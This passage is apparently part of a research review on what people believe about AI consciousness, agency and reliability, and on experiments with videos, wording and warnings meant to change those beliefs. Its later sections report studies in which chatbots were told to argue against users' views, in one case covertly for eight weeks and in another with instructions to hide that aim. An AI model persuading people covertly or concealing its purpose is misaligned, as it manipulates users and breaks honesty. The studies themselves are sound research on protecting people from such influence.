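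### Saying, believing and playing along

People who say in a survey that a chatbot is conscious may not believe it. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead someone to say this, ranging roughly from mere talk to delusion.

Some people say that an AI has a mind without believing it. The company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, advertises it as an empathetic friend that cares, but states on a help page that it is not a sentient being. Peters calls this strategic pretence. A survey respondent may say that an AI has a mind because it seems to be the expected answer (conformist affirmation). A member of a Replika fan forum may say so out of loyalty (allegiance affirmation). Peters compares this with the American conservatives who told pollsters that Barack Obama was the Antichrist but did not panic, as people who believed it presumably would.

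Other people may treat a chatbot's feelings as real during a conversation, much as they would a cartoon character's, while believing that it has none (imaginative affirmation). Someone worried about the harm of ignoring a conscious machine may decide to treat chatbots as conscious without concluding that they are (acceptance).

The remaining five attitudes are beliefs or close to it. Someone with an in-between belief may sincerely say that chatbots are conscious but link them with words such as "unaware" in a test of automatic associations, so they neither quite believe nor quite disbelieve the claim. Someone with an unbiased belief, such as a newcomer who reads a chatbot's fluent talk about feelings and concludes that it has them, would drop the belief on seeing better evidence. Someone with a biased belief explains that evidence away, perhaps because they enjoy the chatbot's company. A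 user with a non-bizarre delusion might remain convinced that a chatbot loves them even as the conviction destroys their marriage. In a bizarre delusion, the chatbot becomes part of a larger fantasy, for example about a godlike AI.

Peters points out that researchers have relied entirely on self-reports. Nobody therefore knows how the Sentience Institute's 17%, or Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds, divides between these attitudes. The same goes for denials, which Peters doesn't analyse. One Sentience Institute respondent described AI systems as "non-living tools", which could be a considered view, the expected answer, or a way of siding with humans.

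Peters also asks when people are to blame for believing a chatbot is conscious without good evidence, using a test from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. An irrational belief is "epistemically innocent" if it significantly helps the person gain knowledge and no less irrational belief available to them would provide the same benefit. For example, someone who knows little about computers might still believe a chatbot is conscious after an expert denies it. The belief helps them make sense of what the chatbot writes and keeps them curious, and they may find the expert's alternative, a machine that talks without understanding, unintelligible. A lonely, bereaved or housebound user may find it too painful to give up the belief. Peters finds no such excuse for someone who keeps the belief because it makes chatting more fun, or for a developer who profits from it.

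These distinctions affect what a prebunk could achieve. A clear explanation of how a program learns to write about feelings could help the newcomer understand the expert's alternative. It would do less for the housebound user, whose obstacle is emotional. People who are pretending or playing along have no false belief to correct. If 30 of the 100 people in a survey said that a chatbot was conscious and 12 of those 30 were playing along, even a perfectly persuasive lesson might leave those 12 answers unchanged, which would lead researchers to underrate the lesson.

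Peters's judgements rest on the premise that experts widely agree that current chatbots aren't conscious. A survey that Peters cites, by Dreksler and colleagues, only partly supports this. The median AI researcher put the chance at 1%, but the mean was 12%, so some must have given much higher answers. Some apparently stubborn believers may therefore weigh the evidence differently, a possibility Peters allows for under unbiased belief.

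Expertise does not reliably protect people from being persuaded by a chatbot. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that LaMDA, one of the company's internal language models, was sentient, because it appeared able to discuss emotions, morality and its own awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. Richard Dawkins, who is famous for explaining how evolution produces the appearance of design without a designer, came to a similar conclusion about Claude. These cases don't show how often experts are persuaded, because experts who remain unconvinced don't make the news.

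Beliefs about agency are even harder to interpret, and good data on them are scarce. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe goals, beliefs and intentions to systems they acknowledge have none. Much of this may be shorthand, as when a driver says the satnav wants to go through Leeds. A researcher who took such remarks literally would report overattribution where there was none. Colombatto and Fleming asked whether ChatGPT could make plans, but the answers can't be scored as right or wrong until someone defines planning and tests ChatGPT for it. People's predictions of what an AI agent will do would be easier to check.

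### Ant-level ratings for humanlike machines

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments by Caviola on possible errors in the other direction. In these, 3,455 people imagined interacting with future AI systems, the most advanced of which were indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functionality. On average, participants rated even these systems as barely conscious, at about the level of an ant and far below a chimpanzee.

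Computational functionalism, the disputed view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, implies that a machine that functions exactly like a human is as conscious as a human. If that view is right, the participants badly underattributed consciousness. If Seth is right that feelings probably depend on being alive, their doubt was reasonable, and even an ant's level may be too high. Nobody can settle this today, so we can't count the ratings as errors.

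A low rating is also ambiguous. One participant may think there is a 3% chance that the machine is as conscious as a human, while another is sure that it has a very dim awareness, and both might choose a number near the bottom of the scale. A third may be certain that no machine could ever feel anything, and that certainty is easier to criticise. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* argues that consciousness in near-term AI might be impossible, "but not obviously so". As evidence, it cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of global workspace theory, who argued with two collaborators in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Many scientists doubt this, but a participant who gives it no chance at all is claiming to know that a leading theory is false.

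The factors that changed people's ratings are more revealing than the average rating. Ratings rose when the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain, which is relevant if functionalism is true, and when it had a physical body, which is relevant on theories that tie consciousness to bodies. They also rose when experts said the system was conscious, which is sensible if the experts had good grounds. They rose most when a human gradually turned into the AI and kept their memories and other psychological traits. But ratings also rose when participants formed an emotional bond with the system. This looks like a reasoning error whichever theory of consciousness is true, because a user's affection is poor evidence of what a machine feels.

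The average also hides a split over the more advanced systems, which many participants rated very low and others very high. If real systems come to resemble the imagined ones, the group that turns out to be wrong will probably be large. Anyone designing a public lesson would then have to address people whose beliefs need to move in opposite directions.

The low ratings don't necessarily conflict with the 60% chance that the median American in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave to AI having subjective experience by 2100. That forecast would come true if a single system anywhere in the world had an ant's level of experience. People may also be more open to the general possibility of conscious AI than to the idea that a particular machine described to them is conscious.

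### What people think AI can do

Beliefs about AI minds can affect beliefs about AI abilities. Most of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most AI researchers did not think experience was necessary for any ability on the list. Someone who shares the public's view and is shown a complex and very good book by an AI must conclude that the AI has experiences, that the book isn't really good, or that they were wrong about what writing requires. The first conclusion risks overattributing sentience, and the second underestimates the AI's capability. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also distinguishes attributing experience to AI from attributing intelligence to it, so a survey needs to ask about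 each separately.

Researchers can check whether beliefs about AI's capabilities are accurate by testing the AI, but surveys rarely include such a check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, in which 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. The 70% are right, since every current model makes mistakes. But "sometimes" could mean one answer in five or one in five hundred, so this question doesn't show whether people expect too many mistakes or too few.

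Answers about trust also follow people's general attitude to AI. Among otherwise similar respondents, those who considered generative AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of highly trusting its results as those who thought it useless. Those who were very or extremely concerned about it had about a quarter of the odds of those with no concern. Some of this trust may be warranted, because people who use AI for tasks it does well have reason to find it both useful and trustworthy, but a question about trustworthiness probably also measures enthusiasm.

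People can still misjudge an AI system after they have tried it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied what users heard about a model's capability while keeping the model the same, and found that their evaluations reflected the expectations this created more than the model's performance.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured both ChatGPT's performance and people's beliefs about it. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. They then paid 911 participants according to how well they predicted the chance that ChatGPT had answered each of ten problems correctly.

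| | Easiest problems for people | Hardest problems for people | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of ChatGPT | About 90% | About 65% | 80% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | About 80% | About 80% | 82% |

Participants expected too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the average prediction was only two points too low, and a survey that asked for one overall figure would have made the participants seem very accurate. They were also sometimes overconfident, since 43% of their predictions were exactly 100%.

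Dreyfuss and Raux call the cause human projection, meaning that people assume what is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. But ChatGPT's success had almost no relation to how hard a problem was for people. Projection also affected what participants learned from examples. They raised their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after seeing it fail at an easy problem than a hard one.

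Strange mistakes can therefore lead people to underestimate an AI system that usually works well. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parents advice. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but they showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its useless ones, which were either understandable misreadings of the question or bizarre. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, whereas a recommendation of baby food is bizarre. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen bizarre ones.

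*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people overestimated AI agents compared with themselves, but underestimated a system whose weaknesses they had seen early on. It also notes that people tend to decide that a language model either can or can't do something, without considering that it might succeed 80% of the time. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes a larger study, with nearly 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. Participants saw a person or a language model get a question right or wrong, then predicted how that person or model would do on a related question. Their predictions were much better for people than for language models.

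In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people could use an AI system to make diagrams, and the researchers set its error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. People used it less when they saw more errors, but contrary to expectation, errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. Projection may matter less for diagrams than for mathematics. It may also affect people's predictions more than their behavior, since someone can think less of a tool and keep using it because it saves effort.

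People's use of AI on simple tasks differs from what they expect. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. About 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. The paper concludes that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment similarly found excessive confidence on easy problems, but about whether AI gets the answer right rather than how much it helps.

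The mathematics experiment is also dated, because it tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which much stronger models have since replaced. Public expectations may have lagged behind this progress, which would make underestimates on hard tasks larger, or publicity may have pushed expectations ahead of it. The national surveys of 2025 and 2026 can't show which happened, because they measured people's impressions without testing the AI systems those people had in mind. These studies therefore don't provide a good estimate of how far Americans as a whole over- or underestimate today's systems.

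If people still make both errors, a general warning that AI is less reliable than it seems could do more harm than good. Suppose such a warning had lowered every prediction in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment by ten points. Predictions for the easiest problems would have fallen from 90% to 80%, the correct figure. Predictions for the hardest problems would have fallen from 65% to 55%, increasing the error from 15 points to 25. The overall average would have gone from two points too low to twelve points too low.

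## Experiments with messages about AI minds

A few researchers have tested what changes people's beliefs about AI by giving them different messages about it and comparing their answers afterwards. In the most direct test, a video presenting language models as companions led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, but a video presenting them as machines did not lead people to attribute fewer.

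### Machines, tools or companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. None of the participants had special knowledge of AI or computer science. Each video lasted less than five minutes. The videos differed in only one part and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn from data.

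Chen and colleagues based the three videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a complicated thing's behaviour by its physical workings, what it is for, or its beliefs and aims. The machine video explained the mechanisms language models use to produce text. The tool video covered the tasks language models are suited to. The companion video presented language models as potential social partners with agency and intentions.

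Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. A factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, sorted the capacities into three groups. Chen and colleagues call one group "emotional", but it includes intentions and free will as well as self-awareness, so it mixes agency with sentience.

| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
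|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| "Emotional", such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video mentioned only five of the 40 capacities, and its effect remained when Chen and colleagues left those five out, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what the narrator said. The effect was modest, however. Companion viewers gave the emotional capacities an average rating of 2.15, so as a group they still credited language models with little inner life.

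Some of the increases were warranted. One of the cognitive capacities was "doing computations", which language models certainly do, so a low rating for it would be underattribution. A video that raises ratings for both computing and self-awareness could correct one error while encouraging another. Chen and colleagues did not compare the ratings with an answer key, so their averages show how far beliefs moved but not whether they became more accurate.

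People who watched the machine or tool video rated mental capacities about the same as people who watched no video, although they had clearly absorbed something from the videos. They felt more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 after the machine video and 5.39 after the tool video, compared with 4.70 with no video). People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models than those who watched no video.

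In August 2025, nine months after the first experiment, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants and asked about ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised attributions. Cognitive ratings were lower than in the first experiment (5.22 versus 5.58 for the same capacities), even though language models had improved in the meantime. This may reflect growing underattribution, but the researchers used different participants and screened them with slightly different questions about their experience of AI.

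### More confident, but not necessarily more accurate

People who had watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who had not (4.95 versus 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups' average attributions were almost the same (2.51 and 2.44). Chen and colleagues conclude that information of any kind can make people more confident in their beliefs about AI minds.

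This is a problem for calibration, which requires confidence to rise only as far as accuracy does. If language models feel nothing, viewers of the companion video moved away from the truth on the emotional capacities. If language models have rich inner lives, viewers of the machine video stayed almost as far from the truth as they would have been without a video. If confidence rose in every video group, as Chen and colleagues' conclusion implies, some viewers became more confident without becoming more accurate in either case.

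Part of the extra confidence may have been justified. Every video explained how language models learn, and viewers who understood this had better grounds for their answers than a guess. A viewer who already believed, hesitantly, that language models do computations would be better calibrated after becoming confident of it. But a five-minute video doesn't justify becoming much surer about whether language models have feelings, because specialists disagree on that question. An average over all the capacities can't show which kind of confidence grew.

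The machine video may have made people more certain of their beliefs about AI minds without changing the beliefs themselves, and so perhaps slower to revise them when the technology changes. Measuring only attributions would not have revealed any increase in certainty.

### Contradictory answers from Theta

The second experiment also tested whether the videos affected how people used a language model. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two options, after reading answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were correct, and half contradicted themselves. One stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there was completely banned.

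Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this figure was nearly identical in all four groups. But the machine video made viewers more selective about which answers they followed, without making them more distrustful overall. Participants as a whole agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its contradictory ones, compared with 87% and 57% among machine viewers. If consistent answers count as the signal, d′ was 0.73 for participants as a whole and 0.96 for machine viewers.

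This selectivity did not help in the experiment, because contradictory answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a useful sign that something is wrong. The result comes from a single experiment and needs repeating, but it suggests that a message can make people read a chatbot's answers more carefully without changing what they believe about its mind.

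Using Theta lowered participants' ratings of language models' cognitive capacities but not their emotional ones. Half the participants gave their ratings after answering the factual questions with Theta, and the other half gave them before. Those who had already used Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not, both among companion viewers (5.41 against 5.83) and among tool viewers (4.79 against 5.33). But Chen and colleagues had made Theta less reliable than the systems people normally use, and the ratings were about language models in general. Participants who generalised from Theta may have underestimated real systems.

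### Human-like wording and alarming content

Some critics blame false beliefs about AI on the words journalists and researchers use. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, objects to calling a chatbot's factual errors "hallucinations" because the word may suggest that the system has experiences. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms affects people's opinions about it.

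Researchers took extracts from published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what people might watch or buy, and made two versions of each extract with the same content. The first version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second replaced this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were "smart engines" in the first version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the second. Each of 718 Americans read seven or eight pages from only one version.

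Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Removing the human-like wording made no substantial difference to their answers. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. The evidence was weaker for language models alone. Bayes factors favoured no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five and weakly favoured an effect on the one about teachers.

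Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing, but even these articles did not clearly change their views on responsibility, jobs or loss of control. The result on society is more reliable than the one on safety testing because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing changed, and Hou and colleagues looked only at the change within this group, so the new questions might explain part of the drop in confidence. The comparison between wordings avoids this problem because everyone in it answered the same questions.

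Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text probably matters more than its style, at least within a single session. They did not ask whether participants thought AI was sentient. The closest measure was how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI system itself, and the results for language models were inconclusive. Someone could also become more inclined to believe that a chatbot has experiences without changing their mind about who is to blame when it gives a restaurant's customers the wrong opening hours, as in one of the scenarios.

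These results are compatible with the effect of Chen and colleagues' companion video, because the video made a claim about what language models are, while Hou and colleagues' edits changed the wording but kept the claims. Deleting "thinks" from an article about a chatbot is therefore unlikely to change readers' opinions much in one sitting. Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of such wording have an effect.

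A chatbot's design can also make it seem more human without making it seem more conscious. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied a chatbot's design and how sociably it talked. Users rated the most human-like version as more "humanlike" than the least human-like one, but not as more intelligent, competent or conscious. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, ratings of human-likeness and mental capacities rose together. Asking people how human an AI system seems therefore doesn't reliably show whether they think it is conscious.

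### Telling people that an AI is autonomous or sentient

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. The descriptions stated outright that Corion had or lacked a property, such as autonomy or sentience. Some participants read that Corion was autonomous, meaning that it could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and others read that it could do neither. In one example, a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature. An autonomous Corion turns itself on and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations, while a sentient Corion feels intense pleasure.

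People believed what they read. In the first experiment, they rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 when the text described it as autonomous and 12 when the text denied this. In the second, the corresponding ratings for sentience were 69 and 6. This is unsurprising, because readers had no other information about the imaginary machine. No group read a neutral description, so we can't tell whether the descriptions mainly raised or lowered the ratings.

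Readers' inferences about the property that the text left out are more informative. Those who read only that Corion was autonomous rated it about 30 points more sentient than those who read only that it was not. Those who read only that it was sentient rated it about 37 points more autonomous than those who read that it was not. These inferences were much weaker in the third and fourth experiments, where everyone read about both properties. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, calculated for the last two experiments from the published F statistics.

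| What participants read | Effect of autonomy on perceived sentience | Effect of sentience on perceived autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| About one property (experiments 1 and 2) | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| About both (experiment 3) | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| About both (experiment 4) | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Readers apparently assume that agency and sentience go together unless told otherwise. If they also assume this about real systems, a lesson explaining that an AI agent chooses its own steps could lead them to think it also has feelings, and a lesson explaining only that a chatbot feels nothing could lead them to underestimate what it can do unsupervised. Mentioning both properties would probably reduce the problem, though people may already have firm opinions about a real system, which readers did not have about Corion.

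The descriptions of Corion also affected attitudes to AI in general. Describing it as autonomous or as sentient tended to increase people's moral consideration for AI systems. Describing it as autonomous made AI seem more threatening in all three experiments that tested this, whereas describing it as sentient did so in only one of three. Support for banning advanced AI followed no consistent pattern. When Corion was described as sentient, support rose in one experiment, fell in another and did not change in a third.

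### Does believing in a mind make people trust the advice?

A common reason to correct beliefs about AI minds is the worry that people who think a chatbot is conscious will trust it too much. Colombatto and colleagues looked for this connection among 410 Americans. Participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had done the task before, and 62% of it was correct, about the same as the participants' own first answers. Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice disagreed with them, but their final answers were no more accurate overall than their first ones.

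People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence followed its advice more often, while people who credited it with more experience, such as happiness or fear, followed it slightly less often. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but there was strong evidence against a positive relationship between consciousness ratings and following advice. Participants' questionnaire answers therefore supported the worry about excessive trust, but their decisions did not.

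These are correlations, and a third factor could explain them, but Chen and colleagues' randomised experiments give them some support. Companion viewers credited language models with more mental capacities than tool viewers did, but trusted the models' outputs less (4.31 against 4.77), and they followed Theta's answers about as often as everyone else did. A lesson on how often a chatbot is wrong seems a more promising way to stop people from following bad factual advice than a lesson on whether it has feelings. Colombatto and colleagues note that the result might differ for advice on relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion could seem more relevant.

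### Why attributions rose but did not fall

The simplest explanation is that the emotional and physiological ratings had little room to fall. People who had not seen the companion video rated emotional capacities 1.62 on average, and the lowest possible rating was 1. The companion video raised this average by 0.53 points. To lower it by as much, the machine video would have had to eliminate about 85% of the 0.62 points between the average and the minimum. Colombatto and colleagues also found ratings near the minimum. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 12 for experience, and 43% gave it the lowest possible rating for consciousness.

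A low average can also hide a minority with strong beliefs to correct. Suppose a tenth of viewers rated emotional capacities at 5 and the rest at about 1.2, for an average of about 1.6. If the machine video persuaded all the strong believers to answer 4 instead, the average would fall by only 0.1. The margin of error for each group in the first experiment was about 0.15, so the researchers could easily have missed such a change. Studies of how to reduce overattribution therefore need to recruit enough people who overattribute.

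The cognitive ratings averaged 4.47, so they had room to fall a long way, but the machine video gave viewers little reason to lower them. Learning how a language model produces text gives viewers no reason to deny that it does computations, and may give them a better reason to affirm it.

Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which Peters calls conformist affirmation. Chen and colleagues asked each viewer to write down one thing they had learned, which could have made the intended message more obvious. Companion viewers who wanted to be helpful could raise their ratings considerably, while machine viewers could hardly lower theirs. We can't tell from the experiment whether participants were trying to be helpful or had changed their beliefs.

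Another explanation is that learning how a machine works does not stop people from seeing a mind in it. In the film *Ex Machina*, an inventor introduces a visitor to an obvious robot to see whether the visitor will still feel that it is conscious. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) discusses this as the "Garland test", after the film's writer, Alex Garland. A system passes if a user attributes consciousness to it while knowing that it is artificial. The strong version of the test also requires the user to have a reasonable technical understanding of the system, which the weak version does not.

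Pollak and colleagues believe that current systems already pass the test for a significant proportion of users. They add an "anti-Garland test", in which the system must keep telling the user that it isn't conscious. The system passes if the user decides that it is conscious and trying to hide it. For such a user, a chatbot's disclaimer would strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. All these tests measure how a person reacts and provide no evidence that the machine is conscious.

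The experimental support for this explanation is mixed. Everyone who watched a video received the same account of how language models learn, yet companion viewers still credited the models with more mental capacities. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which people kept attributing minds to systems after researchers told them the systems were artificial. Hands-on learning may not reduce the tendency either. Jinyoung Han found that 23 people on a course that used ChatGPT saw it as more human-like and trusted it more by the end, but the study was very small and had no comparison group.

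Other evidence suggests that information can help. Pollak and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told children that a robot lacked human psychological capacities. The children then saw it as less human-like in some respects and trusted it less by some measures, but felt just as close to it. The machine video is also a poor test of the Garland explanation, because most participants apparently saw little emotion in language models to begin with.

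Another explanation is that the machine video was not a prebunk. It did not warn viewers that someone might try to persuade them that language models have feelings, or present and refute an argument for that belief. It was closer to McGuire's supportive defence, which gave hardly any protection against a later attack.

Chen and colleagues also did not show anyone the machine video followed by the companion video, which is the sequence needed to test a prebunk. When few people believe that chatbots have feelings, a prebunk would mainly be useful for keeping weak arguments from raising that number. A message could do this well without lowering anyone's ratings beforehand. The fact that ratings did not fall is therefore weak evidence about whether the machine video, or a real prebunk on the same subject, would protect people against the companion message.

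The best-supported explanation for the emotional ratings is that they had little room to move, because this follows from the numbers alone. The other explanations remain possible. Repeating the experiment with more strong believers, a real refutation and a later attempt at persuasion would help to distinguish between them.

### Has anyone corrected underattribution?

None of these experimenters tried to correct people who wrongly deny that an AI system has agency or sentience. The companion video raised viewers' attributions by describing language models as partners with intentions, without presenting evidence that viewers had underestimated them. The expert statements in Caviola's experiments also raised attributions, but the AI systems were imaginary, so there were no facts about them that participants could have gotten wrong.

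The closest test of a correction concerns beliefs about AI capability. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI system recommended whether to judge people in a set of images as over 21, and some participants received information about its accuracy. The system's "over 21" recommendations were right 73.3% of the time. Participants without the information estimated 65.1% on average, and those with it estimated 70.9%, so the information removed most of the underestimate.

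Estimates of the system's overall accuracy are even more encouraging. The typical error was 13.8 points with the information and 18.4 without it, although the average estimate did not reliably change. This could happen if the information raised guesses that were too low and lowered those that were too high. Despite the smaller errors, participants adjusted their judgements to the AI's recommendations in much the same way with or without the information.

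Showing people that a system performs well may not correct underattribution. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people became especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it at work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. This evidence is indirect, because reluctance to use an algorithm isn't the same as underestimating it.

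*Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) was aimed mainly at overattribution of autonomy, but found underattribution. The study showed 9,341 people in six countries videos of robots, some acting autonomously and others controlled remotely by a human operator. The videos of real robots came from Nakajima's own institute, so the correct answers were known. Without any disclosure, participants correctly identified 64.7% of the videos with a remote operator but only 44.6% of those without one. With autonomy as the signal, d′ was only 0.24 and c was 0.26, so participants could barely tell the two apart and leaned towards assuming a remote operator.

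Half the participants saw the videos with a text that disclosed any remote control and explained the visual clues. The text improved their judgement by 2.9 percentage points overall. Almost all of the gain came from videos with a remote operator, so the text reduced overattribution of autonomy but had almost no effect on underattribution. At the end, everyone watched three videos without disclosures. People who had seen the earlier disclosures were still 2.8 points better at recognising remote control. They were neither better nor worse at recognising autonomous robots, so the disclosures had not made them cynical.

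## Experiments with warnings and short training about AI

A short warning that chatbots may be trying to persuade people can roughly halve a chatbot's influence on their political opinions. Researchers have not shown that people who read such a warning stay open to true information from a chatbot. Most tests of warnings and training measure how people respond to a chatbot's arguments and answers, and few measure whether people think it has a mind. The results therefore concern trust in what AI says and does, and provide only indirect evidence about what people believe AI is.

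### A warning before a political conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Each participant gave an opinion on a political topic, talked to a language model for at least three exchanges, and then gave their opinion again. Orchinik and Rand instructed the model to argue against the participant's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started near the middle of the opinion scale.

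Before the conversation, some participants read a four-sentence warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also read that models sometimes make unintentional mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning is only half of a prebunk, because it contains no refutation.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced the model's influence by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.23 points, though the interval just included zero (−6.51 to 0.04). Adding to the warning which side the model would take made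 no clear difference (a reduction of 3.50 points).

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8 to 59.5). In points, the pooled reduction was only 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned participants moved on average towards the model's position. The proportions differ because the 48.1% is an average of percentage reductions calculated separately for each topic or style of argument, and because the two pooled averages weight the experiments differently.

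Some of the 8.4-point change probably wasn't persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, and the model nearly always argued for a milder answer. A warning can't remove this part of the change, so it may have blocked a larger share of the persuasion than the percentage suggests.

General trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100 relative to the unwarned group, with an interval from −2.35 to 0.69, so the warning probably didn't cause a large loss of trust. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion.

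The experiments can't establish that, because every warned participant faced a model that was trying to change their mind, never one that was correcting a mistake or giving balanced advice. A warned person might still say they trust AI in general but dismiss a chatbot's sound advice to see a doctor about a changing mole. Most of the political questions also have no agreed right answer, so, as in McGuire's experiments, a stubborn participant scores as well as a discerning one. Orchinik and Rand leave the warning's effect on helpful persuasion to future work.

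### Which part of the warning works?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not seem to make them harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its aim of persuading them. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

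The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions, however, gave participants information that they could not see for themselves. Naming the model's side made no clear difference in the American experiment, so people may resist because they know that a chatbot could be trying to persuade them.

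The British chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence. If its facts were right, showing people those instructions halved the effect of accurate information. People also rated the chatbot about five points colder after reading them. They may have been right to object to its hidden aim, even though that aim didn't make its facts false.

The usefulness of these warnings also depends on how persuasive chatbots are outside experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform built for the study. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had a single openly persuasive conversation.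 A warning that halved both effects would prevent 0.18 standard deviations of change in the open conversation but only 0.017 over eight weeks of covert persuasion. If everyone who used a chatbot saw the warning, even a small loss of useful advice could outweigh the smaller benefit.

### When the chatbot is right

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and why they believed it, and a language model tried to persuade them otherwise with evidence. In the first experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. In the second, which used a newer model, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell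 by only 3.8 points, so the corrections apparently worked mainly because they contained good evidence.

In one version of the first experiment, which comes close to the test that the political experiments lack, Costello and colleagues told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only a reduction of more than half in the AI's effect. But the analysis gives a probability of at least 97% that at least half the effect remained, so the announcement probably reduced persuasion less than the warnings did in the political experiments.

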